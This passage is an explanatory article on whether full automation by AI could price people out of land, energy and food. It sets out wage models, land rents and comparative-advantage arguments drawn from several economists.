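# Humans priced out of land, energy and food in an AI-driven economy

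## What does it mean to be priced out of the means of life?

A person priced out of the means of life cannot afford the food, water, shelter and energy needed to stay alive, even though all of these are on sale. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the idea refers to a possible future in which machines do most work more cheaply than people can, wages fall, and whoever runs the machines buys land, electricity and raw materials at prices that ordinary households cannot match. In this future, all land and power stations are bought lawfully, and total output may be growing faster than ever.

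*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines how people might lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. It briefly raises the possibility that AI systems might outcompete people for "crucial scarce resources such as land, energy, and raw materials", making necessities unaffordable in an economy that looks rich. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) notes that prices cannot all fall relative to one another, so if computers, robots and human labour become cheaper, housing, energy and food may become more expensive in comparison. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the probability that wages will fall too low to live on, but says this is not a prediction of starvation. Wages that low would lead to starvation only if much else also happened.

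### The budget condition

Whether someone can stay alive by buying what he or she needs comes down to an inequality. Over a year,

$$W + R + T \ge \sum_i p_i b_i$$

On the left, $W$ is wages. $R$ is capital income, or income from owning things: interest, dividends, rents, profits and funded pensions. $T$ is transfers, the income or goods a person receives without work or ownership, whether from a government, a charity or a relative. On the right, $b_i$ is the amount of necessity $i$ that a person needs to stay alive and $p_i$ is its current price, so the sum is the cost of subsistence. People can get through a bad year by selling possessions or running down savings, but they can't do so indefinitely.

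Suppose a woman earns $12,000 a year, owns nothing and receives no transfers. Subsistence costs her $9,000, of which $4,000 goes on rent, $3,000 on food and $2,000 on energy and water. If food and rent double while her pay stays the same, she needs $16,000, and her pay covers three quarters of it. If prices stay the same and her pay falls to $6,750, it also covers three quarters of what she needs. In both cases her real wage, meaning what her pay can buy, has fallen by 44 per cent.

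However, she is $2,250 short after the pay cut and $4,000 short after the price rise, so a benefit fixed at $2,250 would cover her shortfall only in the first case.

Whether she owns her home matters more than either number. If she does, a doubling of rents costs her nothing, and $12,000 comfortably covers the $8,000 she still needs for food, energy and water. She could still afford these after the pay cut. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models this formally by counting the value of a person's fixed assets as part of what they can spend. Someone who uses an amount $s$ of land and owns an amount $E$ gains or loses in proportion to $E - s$ when the price of land rises. A tenant who owns no land ($E = 0$) bears the full increase on every square metre they use, while a landlord who owns more than they use ($E > s$) gains.

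### A field, four workers and a machine

A farm with a single field can illustrate most of the economics behind the argument. The field yields more grain as more people work on it, but each extra person adds less than the one before.

| Workers | Harvest (tonnes) | Added by the last worker | Wage per worker | Left for the landowner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
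| 3 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The extra output from one more unit of an input is its marginal product. In a competitive market, this sets the input's pay. No farmer will pay the last worker more than that worker adds, and because the workers are interchangeable, none of the others can hold out for more. The field is a fixed factor, an input that investment cannot increase, while ploughs and computer chips are reproducible factors, which investment can increase. As the number of workers grows, the landowner's income rises from nothing to 12 tonnes without any effort by the landowner. This income is scarcity rent, which an owner receives because the supply of the thing owned cannot grow to meet demand.

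If the fourth worker is a machine that does exactly what a person does, which economists call a perfect substitute, the harvest rises from 24 tonnes to 28. Each of the three people's wages falls from 6 tonnes to 4, the machine's owner collects 4, and the landowner collects 12. The labour share, the part of total income that goes to people for their work, drops from 75 per cent to 43. If a person needs 5 tonnes a year to live, the three workers can no longer live on their wages, as they could before the machine came, even though the farm now grows enough to feed five people.

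The table holds farming methods constant, which favours the pessimistic case. If machines also breed better seed, every figure in the harvest column goes up, and wages may rise too. Returns to scale describe how output changes when the inputs under study all grow in the same proportion. Doubling the workers from two to four raises the harvest from 18 tonnes to 28, which is less than double, so returns to labour alone are decreasing. Doubling both the workers and the field doubles the harvest, so returns to land and labour together are constant. Barnett makes the same point with two identical Earths, which would together produce exactly twice as much as one. Returns are increasing if doubling the inputs more than doubles output, as it might when a larger workforce also contains more inventors.

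### Malthus, and how industrial countries got away

People once played the part of the machine in that example. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population tends to outrun food. What holds it back is either fewer births, through late marriage for example, or more deaths, through disease, war and extreme poverty. An economy in which population grows until income per head falls to subsistence is called Malthusian after him. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, sets out the usual modern version in four equations. Without their random shocks they are:

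$$w_t = \alpha_t - \beta p_t$$
$$b_t = c_1 + \gamma w_t$$
$$d_t = c_2 - \delta w_t$$
$$p_{t+1} = p_t + b_t - d_t$$

Here $w$ is the logarithm of the real wage, $p$ the logarithm of population, $\alpha$ the level of technology, and $b$ and $d$ the birth and death rates. More people means lower wages, because land is fixed. Higher wages mean more births and fewer deaths. Population therefore settles only when births equal deaths, and solving for that point gives a wage of $(c_2 - c_1)/(\gamma + \delta)$. Technology does not appear in the answer. A better plough raises wages for a while, more children survive, and the country ends up with more people living about as poorly as their grandparents. (The resting point need not be the bare biological minimum. Where couples marry late, births and deaths balance at a somewhat kinder wage.)

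England fits the pattern well for several centuries. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) traces wages and population there from 1250 to 1870. Between 1300 and 1450, a time of repeated plague, the population halved and real wages rose substantially. By 1630 the population had recovered and wages had fallen, leaving both almost exactly where they had been in 1300. The authors infer that productivity did not grow before 1600. This inference assumes that employers paid workers their marginal product, which the authors call a strong assumption for the period.

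Productivity then grew by about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. This was slow by modern standards, and real wages still stagnated through much of the eighteenth century because the population was growing so fast. The bigger change was that production came to depend less on land. In 1560 nearly nine tenths of the energy used in England and Wales came from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which need fields or forests. By 1850 coal supplied 92 per cent, and total energy use had grown more than tenfold since 1700. Parents in the industrial countries later began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so population growth no longer cancelled out the gains.

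Korinek describes the escape as a change in which input was scarce. In the Malthusian age output depended on land and labour; land was the bottleneck and people multiplied, so that, in his words, "the marginal human was dispensable". In the industrial age output came to depend on capital and labour. Factories multiplied, people became the bottleneck, and their pay rose with an output that has grown about twentyfold. His formula for an economy after full automation, the state in which machines can produce everything people produce at lower cost than human labour, is

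$$Y = A\,F(K, L + M)$$

where $Y$ is output, $A$ technology, $K$ ordinary capital, $L$ human labour and $M$ machines that do the same work. The plus sign is what matters. Labour is once again something that can multiply, although this time the newcomers are not people.

They could also arrive much faster. Bouscasse and colleagues found that population once responded only weakly to income. A doubling of real incomes added just 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade, and England took more than a century to recover half of the population it lost to plague. Wages could therefore stay well above the level where they would eventually settle for generations. By contrast, Barnett notes that the world's stock of computing power doubles every few years.

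### The argument in five premises

Getting from here to people who cannot afford to live takes five premises.

| Premise | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Machines can replace human labour in all work. | How could full automation push wages below the cost of staying alive? Would trade, or work that people do for each other, keep wages above survival? |
| Some of the things people need are fixed in supply and useful to machines. | When would AI make land, energy and food more expensive? |
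| Spending on behalf of machines raises the price of those things. | What happens if machines compete with people as buyers? Are data centres already outbidding households and farms? |
| Many people own too little to pay. | How many people could live on capital if labour lost its value? |
| Nobody makes up the difference. | Would governments and owners support people whose work has no value? Which rules would keep land, energy and food within reach? |

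Past famines and the diversion of crops into fuel in 2007–2008 are the closest we have to a test of the later premises, though they did not involve AI.

People can be priced out of the means of life even if AI does not replace all human labour. The woman whose rent doubled went hungry although her pay had not changed, and Amartya Sen built his theory of famine on people who starved while food was available. Full automation would extend the risk across trades. Today a person whose trade collapses can hope to find another that still pays, but under full automation there may be none left.

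The assumption that land and energy are fixed in supply is also questionable. Land had been a bottleneck in England for centuries before coal eased it, and Korinek expects something similar to happen again. He notes that high land prices have led to skyscrapers and that nuclear fusion may one day ease the limits on energy. He still regards physical space on Earth as limited and likely to rise in value. So the assumption is probably safe for land but less so for energy, at least over the decades of the transition.

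Song gives a good reason to doubt that cheap AI must make land expensive. In the model, the total rent on a fixed good such as land rises only if people end up spending less on automated goods. If automation makes those goods cheap and people buy so many more that their total spending on them grows, less money is left to bid for land, and rents fall. The argument is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, because Song's model includes only consumers as buyers of the fixed good and leaves out buyers who want land for machines.

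The sharpest disagreement is over whether other income would make up for wages too low to live on. Barnett thinks wages will more likely than not fall below subsistence within a century, but expects that people could still live well on dividends, government welfare and charity. Korinek thinks a small share of a fast-growing output would be enough to compensate workers, but grants that the politics may be hard. The Intelligence Curse, an online essay, is more pessimistic. It argues that states and companies look after people largely because people bring in revenue. Once machines bring in the revenue instead, it argues, the powerful will stop investing in everyone else, who will then be unable to sustain themselves.

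Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his reading, the feedback loops in these scenarios only make matters worse. This seems right as a criticism of how the scenarios are built, since hungry majorities have seldom been passive. But it leaves open whom the opposition would be fighting and whether it would win.

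### Robbery, unemployment and inequality

People can be priced out of the means of life without AI systems suddenly seizing power by force or deception, the scenario that much of the literature on AI risk concerns. Courts and police may work perfectly well, which is part of the problem, because they enforce the owner's right to keep a hungry person out of a full warehouse. An AI that never lies, steals or breaks the law could therefore take part in the whole process.

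Being priced out differs from ordinary unemployment, in which a person lacks a job but jobs still pay enough to live on. The usual remedies for unemployment are time, retraining or more spending. A person can be priced out while fully employed, if their wages are too low to live on. *on comparative advantage and agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that new jobs may well appear, but that no economic law ensures "that they will pay above a threshold". It compares people with horses, which still have some uses but are far fewer than before the car.

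Inequality alone does not count as being priced out either. If the owners of machines become a thousand times richer while the woman in the example keeps her $12,000 and her $9,000 of costs, she can still cover those costs. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people keep their purchasing power, or perhaps even gain some, while their influence over what the economy produces shrinks towards nothing. They consider that an enormous loss too, even though everyone can still afford to eat.

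When a good is fixed in supply, however, becoming relatively poorer can be enough to price someone out of it. Factories can bake more bread for the poor without taking any from the rich, but one person can get more land only if someone else has less. In Song's model, once spending on automated goods has settled, each person's share of the fixed good is a weighted average of their share of all purchasing power and the share of the fixed good they already own. With equal weights, someone who owns no land and has one per cent of the purchasing power gets half of one per cent of the land. If other people's incomes grow a hundredfold and hers stays the same, she gets about a hundredth of that. Whether she can live on it depends on how much food and shelter a small plot can be made to provide.

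## How could full automation push wages below the cost of staying alive?

In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but by 1821 he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) trace this change in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. They quote a private letter from that year in which he wrote that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor".

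Ricardo argued publicly that machinery could put people out of work in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He imagines a farmer with a hundred men who finds that he could produce more by feeding horses with the food that supports fifty of them. If the farmer switches, some of the men lose their jobs unless his income grows enough to keep them as well as the horses. Ricardo still thought it would be a mistake to discourage machinery, because inventions arrive gradually and the extra profits turn into savings that employ more people. He also relied on the fact that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", which would stop being true under full automation.

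### A formula with land in it

Barnett puts the problem in modern notation. He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can stand in for human workers in every task, and adds land to the usual inputs of labour and capital:

$$Y = A\,L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

$Y$ is output, $A$ technology, $L$ labour, $K$ capital and $W$ land (in the earlier budget condition, $W$ meant wages). In a competitive market, each exponent is the share of income that goes to the owners of that input, so $c = 0.1$ means landowners receive a tenth of all income. Doubling labour, capital and land together would double output, but the amount of land is fixed.

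The wage is the marginal product of labour:

$$w = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial L} = a A\, L^{a-1} K^b W^c$$

If AI systems count as labour, and labour and capital both grow $N$-fold while land and technology stay fixed, the wage is multiplied by $N^{a-1}$ because there are more workers and by $N^{b}$ because there is more capital for them to use. The combined effect is to multiply the wage by $N^{a+b-1} = N^{-c}$.

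| Land's share of income | Growth of labour and capital | Change in the wage | Productivity needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000-fold | −50% | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 1,000,000-fold | −75% | 4.0 times |
| 2% | 1,000-fold | −13% | 1.15 times |
| 2% | 1,000,000-fold | −24% | 1.32 times |

Wages fall less than one might expect in a world with a thousand times as many workers. If the thousandfold expansion takes twenty years, productivity growth of 3.5 per cent a year would keep wages level when land earns 10 per cent of income, and 0.7 per cent a year would be enough when land earns 2 per cent. In England, productivity grew by about half a per cent a year between 1810 and 1860. The woman who earns $12,000 and needs $9,000 to live would fall below subsistence after an 18-fold expansion if land earns 10 per cent, but only after a 1.8 million-fold expansion if it earns 2 per cent.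 Someone who earns $50,000 with the same needs would stay above subsistence until labour and capital had grown about 28 million-fold, even with land at 10 per cent.

But those figures hold the price of necessities steady, and the same formula implies that land rents rise steeply. The wage divided by the rent on a unit of land is $(a/c)(W/L)$, so when the number of workers rises a thousandfold, an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before, whatever the value of $c$. With land at 10 per cent of income, rents rise about 500-fold. If just $90 of the woman's $9,000 pays for land she cannot do without, the rent on that land rises to about $45,000. In reality people would build upwards and grow food on less ground, and the amount of land they could save matters more to her than the size of the pay cut.

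In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) see the same danger even where wages don't fall. They describe a city where workers can buy as many manufactured goods as ever, but rich owners of property take the homes near the centre and everyone else commutes from further and further out.

### When capital lags behind

Wages could also fall much faster, for a reason unrelated to land, if AI workers multiply faster than physical capital. The number of AI workers could grow as fast as computing power, whereas Barnett points out that doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. If the number of AI workers grows by a factor of $N$ and capital does not grow at all, the wage is multiplied by $N^{a-1}$, where $a$ is labour's share of income. With a thousandfold increase in AI workers and a labour share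 of 60 per cent, the wage falls by 94 per cent.

Korinek and Stiglitz work out who gains from such a fall. They write output much as Korinek does, as $Y = F(K, H + M)$, with $H$ for human labour and $M$ for machines, and assume constant returns. One more machine then changes the incomes of everyone already in the economy as follows:

$$(H + M)\,F_{LL} + K\,F_{KL} = 0$$

The first term is the pay that existing human and machine workers lose, and the second is the extra income that capital owners gain. The two cancel exactly, and the new machine adds its own output, so the economy as a whole is richer.

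If investors then build enough factories and roads to match the new workforce, the wage climbs back to where it started. Korinek and Stiglitz say that workers would be no worse off in absolute terms, although their share of income would shrink towards zero. They cite research suggesting that the adjustment could take decades. But if production needs an input that nobody can make more of, they say, that input eventually limits growth, real wages fall and the input's owners collect all the rents. They call this the "return of scarcity".

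### How hard is land to replace?

Both values of $c$ in the table are illustrations, and good measurements are hard to find. The World Bank series that Our World in Data (2025) republishes counts income from oil, gas, coal, minerals and forests, calculated as each commodity's price minus its average production cost. The series leaves out the land under farms and houses, which the argument is mostly about. *Total rents from natural resources*, a study of Switzerland that does use land prices, calls empirical estimates of total rents scarce.

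Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, nevertheless thinks the land effect is weak at present. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he reasons that owners of natural resources receive only a relatively small share of output, and adds that this holds as long as the economy does not change too much.

That qualification is important because Barnett's formula fixes land's share at $c$ however crowded the world becomes. A more general formula lets the share move:

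$$Y = A\left[(1-c)\,X^{\rho} + c\,W^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

$X$ is labour and capital combined, $c$ is now land's initial share, and $X$ and $W$ both start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-\rho)$, measures how readily producers use less land when it becomes more expensive. When the elasticity is one, the formula becomes Barnett's. At other elasticities, the same thousandfold growth in labour and capital gives very different wages.

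| Land's initial share | Easy to replace (elasticity 2) | Barnett's formula (elasticity 1) | Hard to replace (elasticity ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10% | −50% | −99.99% |
| 2% | −2% | −13% | −99.8% |

When land is hard to replace, wages fall almost to zero even if landowners start with only 2 per cent of income, and landowners end up with 95 per cent. Productivity would have to rise about 440-fold to keep wages level, compared with 15 per cent under Barnett's formula. When land is easy to replace, the expansion barely affects wages. Land's share of income today is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to wages. It matters much more how easily other inputs could replace land at levels of output that no economy has ever reached. England's switch from firewood to coal is an encouraging precedent for energy, but coal could not replace the land people lived on.

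*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) works through one model of the pessimistic case and suggests that the same logic applies to many others. If any economy is placed inside a larger one that also needs a fixed and hard-to-replace resource, the owners of that resource end up with approximately all the output. The effect on wages also depends on which technology improves. In a model with an elasticity of one, wages fall to zero if robots and ordinary equipment improve at the same rate, but stagnate if only the equipment improves, because better equipment makes up for the crowding of the land.

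### Land can matter before the last job goes

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Automation starts with the simplest tasks and moves up. As long as enough tasks still need people, labour is scarce and earns more than the equivalent amount of capital. Past a certain threshold, too few of these tasks remain to employ everyone. Some people then have to work alongside machines on automated tasks, and everyone's wage drops to what the equivalent capital earns. In the paper's simulation of full automation within twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the process is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.

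Korinek and Suh also simulate an economy in which machines take over one per cent of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks always remain. Without a fixed factor, wages grow forever. When they add a fixed factor that earns 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The fixed factor makes each additional machine less profitable, so people stop adding to the capital stock once the return only just covers wear and tear and compensates them for waiting to consume. Automation continues, and eventually there are more tasks that machines can do than there is capital to do them well, so people compete with machines again. Wages could therefore collapse even if there are always some jobs that machines can't do.

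How far wages would fall is less clear. In the version without land, the parameter values that Korinek and Suh use imply that the wage falls by 64 per cent, from about 1.40 at the start to 0.50 after full automation. Trammell calls their calculation of where wages would settle misguided. As he describes it, they fit a formula with two parameters to today's economy, one for how easily capital replaces labour and one for the relative shares of capital and labour. They then move the first to perfect substitution while holding the second constant. He sees no reason to hold the second constant, and holding some other combination constant could produce almost any wage. He reports that Korinek agreed with him on this.

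In the March 2024 paper, full automation instead happens one task at a time, but the paper makes a similar assumption, that a unit of capital does exactly as much of any automated task as a unit of labour. The 64 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence. The objection doesn't change the direction of the result with a fixed factor, because that comes from investment running out of profitable uses.

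### Why machine workers remove the floor

In a Malthusian economy, wages that fall too low eventually recover because the population shrinks. In the earlier example of the field, each person needs 5 tonnes of grain a year. If four people work it, each earns 4 tonnes. When one of them dies or leaves, the remaining three earn 6 tonnes each.

Suppose instead that three people and some machines work the field, and that a machine costs 2 tonnes a year to run and replace. The first machine brings the wage down to 4 tonnes. A second machine, as the fifth worker, adds 2 tonnes by the same pattern. That just covers its cost, so the owner adds it too, and everyone now earns 2. If one of the three people starves, the last worker adds 4 tonnes again, so the owner buys a third machine to replace the lost labour. The wage then returns to 2 instead of staying higher for the survivors.

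In Barnett's version of the argument, the cost of running an AI, which he expects to be mainly energy, replaces human subsistence as the lower limit on wages. He thinks this limit could be far below what a person needs. People get tired, are often lazy and have limited memory, so a machine using as much energy as a human body could do much more work. The argument allows machines to be expensive at first, but requires that their running costs eventually fall below the cost of keeping a person alive.

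Wages that low might show up as unemployment. Korinek and Stiglitz note that once a worker's marginal product is below the cost of living, the worker can't survive on the wage employers would pay. Without government support, such people are out of work even though jobs exist for them in theory.

### Barnett's odds

Barnett expects two periods. In the first, a larger workforce of people and AIs also produces more inventions, and technology may improve fast enough for wages to rise for many years after AGI arrives. In the second, inventions become rare because technology approaches physical limits. To show that such limits exist, he calculates that productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, limited land and energy start to lower wages.

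He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer dealing with people, and a period in which few would trust an AI to manage or govern. He does not predict starvation, since people could live on other income, but he does not rule out their losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

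Neither number comes from the model. A limit that becomes obvious over 30,000 years gives little reason to expect trouble by 2125, unless AI speeds up invention so much that the easy discoveries soon run out. The 20-year figure presumably rests on capital lagging behind, since Barnett thinks technology is still far from its limits. If so, it is a guess about how quickly AI systems could build factories, roads and power stations.

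### When full automation raises wages

Trammell agrees that full automation would greatly increase output and greatly reduce labour's share of it. Total pay is output multiplied by that share, so it could rise or fall. In his analysis, the result depends on returns to scale and on whether workers still add something that machines do not.

| Returns to scale | Imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
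|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Wages may rise or fall |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

In the first column, machines could run the whole economy alone, but people are still somewhat more useful when there are more machines. Trammell's example for constant returns is $Y = (\sqrt{AK} + \sqrt{BL})^2$, where $A$ and $B$ are the technologies that improve capital and labour. With $A$, $B$ and $L$ set to 1, increasing capital from 1 to 100 raises the wage from 2 to 11. If capital and labour are instead perfect substitutes with decreasing returns, as in $Y = \sqrt{AK + BL}$, the same increase in capital cuts the wage by 86 per cent.

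The case in between, perfect substitutes with constant returns, is $Y = AK + BL$. Here the wage is $B$, however many machines are added. It might still change suddenly when robots first arrive. Wages rise if building a robot takes a lot of capital compared with the equipment that workers use, because much of the new capital then goes into equipment, and they fall if building a robot takes little.

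Under constant returns, full automation need not lower wages. This conflicts with a common intuition, which Trammell puts as the question of why anyone would hire him at a decent wage when a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Because that kilowatt-hour can now do a person's work, it has become extremely valuable, and the owner of the power station can charge a lot for it. The intuition is right about a single trade, where an influx of robots lowers the price of what the trade sells. Extending it to the whole economy requires the further assumption that something else is running short.

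Economists, he says, tend to make a different mistake. They assume that with constant returns and imperfect substitutes, more capital can only help workers. This is true if all capital is alike, but investors can choose between machines that help people and machines that work alone:

$$Y = A(1-z)K + (zK)^{\alpha}(BL)^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $z$ is the fraction of capital that goes into tools for human workers, and $\alpha$ is the share of income that capital earns in the part of the economy where people use those tools. Investors move capital between tools and unaided machines until both earn the same return. As unaided machines become more productive ($A$ rises), tools have to earn a higher return, so fewer of them are worth keeping. If $\alpha$ is one third, a hundredfold rise in $A$ cuts wages to a tenth. To prevent that, the technology that helps people would have to improve about half as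 fast as the technology that replaces them. This mechanism doesn't involve land. A carpenter's pay falls because investors buy servers, which earn more than saws.

### Restrepo's case for higher wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion from Barnett. In his model, people or compute (computing power) can do any kind of work $\omega$:

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

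$X$ is the amount of work done, $L$ is the people doing it, $Q$ is the compute assigned to it, and $\alpha(\omega)$ is the compute it takes to replace one person. AGI means that $\alpha(\omega)$ eventually becomes finite for every kind of work. Restrepo also assumes that total compute grows without bound and there are constant returns to scale in people and compute together.

Some work has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, such as producing energy and feeding people. He calls this bottleneck work and shows that machines eventually take it on in every case. Other work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may stay with people. In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

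$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s \mathrm{CEU}(s)\,H(s)\right)$$

where $H(s)$ is the number of people with skill $s$, $\mathrm{CEU}(s)$ is the compute needed to replace one of them at the most demanding task they do, and $A$ is now the output from one unit of compute. A worker's wage is therefore $A \times \mathrm{CEU}(s)$. An employer who hires her frees that much compute for other uses, and competition forces the employer to pay her what it is worth. People whose work nobody automates earn less than this cap, because otherwise someone would automate it.

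Computing power keeps growing while wages do not, so the share of income that goes to workers approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second and that the economy's computers might one day perform $10^{54}$. On those figures, everyone alive today would together earn less than one part in $10^{26}$ of all income.

He nevertheless proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. With constant returns, a small group of workers who moved to a zone without AGI and worked the old way would each produce as much as before. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. In a competitive market, any such move would already have happened, so they must earn at least their old wages.

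The result concerns workers as a group, and some of them could still lose badly. Restrepo finds that wages may drop suddenly for people whose last unautomated task becomes automatable overnight. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) also assumes constant returns and leaves out land, although people in its model still help to build the AI. In that model, the workers AI replaces take an absolute pay cut even as total output grows.

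The proof works only if people in the zone need nothing that the AGI economy also has a use for. Restrepo acknowledges that with other finite resources "the logic breaks down", because people in the zone would have to compete for them. He and Barnett differ on this assumption. If land's share $c$ is zero in Barnett's formula, $N^{-c}$ is always 1, so adding machines cannot lower the wage. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy among the resources that grow without bound, whereas Barnett assumes that investment cannot expand energy or land. Trammell's carpenter has a similar problem, because he would need saws in the zone, and their owners would want the higher return available outside.

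Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, combined wages and land rents would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". In the example of the field, whether the three people can live on their income depends on who owns the land. Each needs 5 tonnes of grain to live. If they own the field in equal shares, each receives 8 tonnes in wages and rent before any machine arrives, 8 with one machine and 8.7 with two. If a landlord owns it, each receives 6 tonnes before any machine arrives, 4 with one machine and 2 with two.

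## Would trade, or work that people do for each other, keep wages above survival?

Someone who is worse than a machine at every task can still gain by trading with the machine's owner. The reason is comparative advantage, which Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would. Economists often cite this against forecasts that AI will make human labour worthless. They are right that trade would continue, but it might not pay enough to live on.

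### Loaves and shirts

Suppose a woman owns a small wheat plot and needs 4 loaves a day to live. In a day she can produce 6 loaves or mend 3 shirts. A machine can produce 60 loaves or mend 6 shirts. The machine is better at both, but its owner gives up 10 loaves for each shirt it mends, while she gives up only 2. If they trade at 5 loaves a shirt, she earns 15 loaves a day by mending instead of producing 6, and the owner gives up 5 loaves for each mended shirt instead of 10.

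Suppose engineers improve the machine until it can mend 60 shirts a day. The owner then gives up only one loaf for each shirt it mends, so the woman does better going back to making bread. She makes 6 loaves a day, eats 4 and trades 2. If she then loses her plot and has only a few window boxes, she can make just one loaf a day. Mending is her best work again, and both sides gain at any price between a third of a loaf and one loaf per shirt. But even at one loaf per shirt, she earns only 3 loaves a day, one fewer than she ate before.

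| | Machine's day | Woman's day | Most she can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 loaves or 6 shirts | 6 loaves or 3 shirts | 30 loaves |
| The machine gets better at mending | 60 loaves or 60 shirts | 6 loaves or 3 shirts | 6 loaves |
| She also loses her plot | 60 loaves or 60 shirts | 1 loaf or 3 shirts | 3 loaves |

In the last row, trade triples her income, but she still starves. Comparative advantage means she can do at least as well with trade as without it, but if she could not survive without trade, this doesn't guarantee that trade will raise her income enough to live on.

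The woman might well get the best price in the range. In Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises. Restrepo points out that if one partner is large enough, it makes both goods and its own costs set their relative price. His slides for the paper imagine AI making only bread and people making only wine. Bread output would keep growing while wine output stood still, and people would want more wine to go with the bread, so AI would make wine too. Similarly, the owner of many machines would use them for both baking and mending, and a mended shirt would sell for one loaf. The woman would then receive all the gains from the trade, but they would still be too small for her to live on.

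### If computing power stays scarce

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, is more hopeful. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but notes that computing power will always be limited. In his example, the computing power AI needs to see a patient for an hour produces $1,000 of value there, but would produce $2,000 if AI used it for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour with the patient. It makes sense for the human to see the patient, even though AI is five times better at it, because the computing power is worth more in engineering.

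Smith argues that cheaper computing would not undermine this. More AI would make society richer, and a richer society would want more from AI, so the value of using AI elsewhere would keep rising. He suggests that if average income reached $10 million, rich people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor or $300 for a haircut.

The example is better at explaining who does the work than how much they earn. If the doctor's hour produced 20 cents of value instead of $200, it would still make sense to give her the appointment, but she couldn't live on the fee. The claim that AI's time would keep getting more valuable is also doubtful. In Restrepo's model, the real price of computing power settles at a constant level, which is why wages stop growing.

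Smith sees a bigger problem with energy, which people need to live, unlike computing power. If energy were all it took to make more computing power, he writes, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He doubts that energy will be the only limit, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. Yet expensive factories have not kept computing power scarce. By Restrepo's figures, the world's total rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and has risen about a thousandfold again since. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he said the main economic danger was AI taking so much land and energy that too little is left for people, and called for some legal limit on data centres.

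### Scarce labour or a manufactured good?

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) traces much of this disagreement to two principles that economists usually apply to different things. He treats AGI as a package of chips, software, electricity and remotely operated robots, and asks what will happen to its price.

One principle from labour economics is that when more workers arrive, wages may dip, but people find new things for them to do and labour keeps its value. If AGI is like labour, there will be profitable work for any amount of it, so its price will stay high and people can still earn a good living alongside it. Byrnes compares this to Bob, an excellent employee whose roommate Alice is better in every way. Bob still finds a well-paid job because the local economy can use both of them.

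The other principle comes from manufacturing. When demand for a product rises, its price may go up for a while, but it comes back down as firms build more factories and learn to make the product more cheaply. A company could make more copies of an AI, though not of Alice. If AGI is like socks or solar panels, it becomes cheap, and people have to compete with it.

Byrnes guesses that an hour of AGI would probably cost well under $0.10 to run at today's prices. If an hour of human work is worth no more than that, the woman who needs $9,000 a year would earn at most $876, even if she worked every hour of the year.

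Both principles could hold for a while if demand from new uses for AGI and supply from new factories to make it both kept growing quickly. The price at any moment would depend on which was ahead. Byrnes thinks the economy would then grow by far more than 100 per cent a year, which conflicts with a third principle, that economies do not grow that fast. He calls this a trilemma because economists can't consistently hold all three principles.

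If AGI is expensive, the reason also matters. If chips are the bottleneck, human work keeps its value and bread need not cost any more, which is the situation Smith hopes for. If electricity is the bottleneck, human work may also pay well in money, but heating homes and making fertiliser take electricity too, so the cost of living would rise and people might be no better fed.

### What happened to horses

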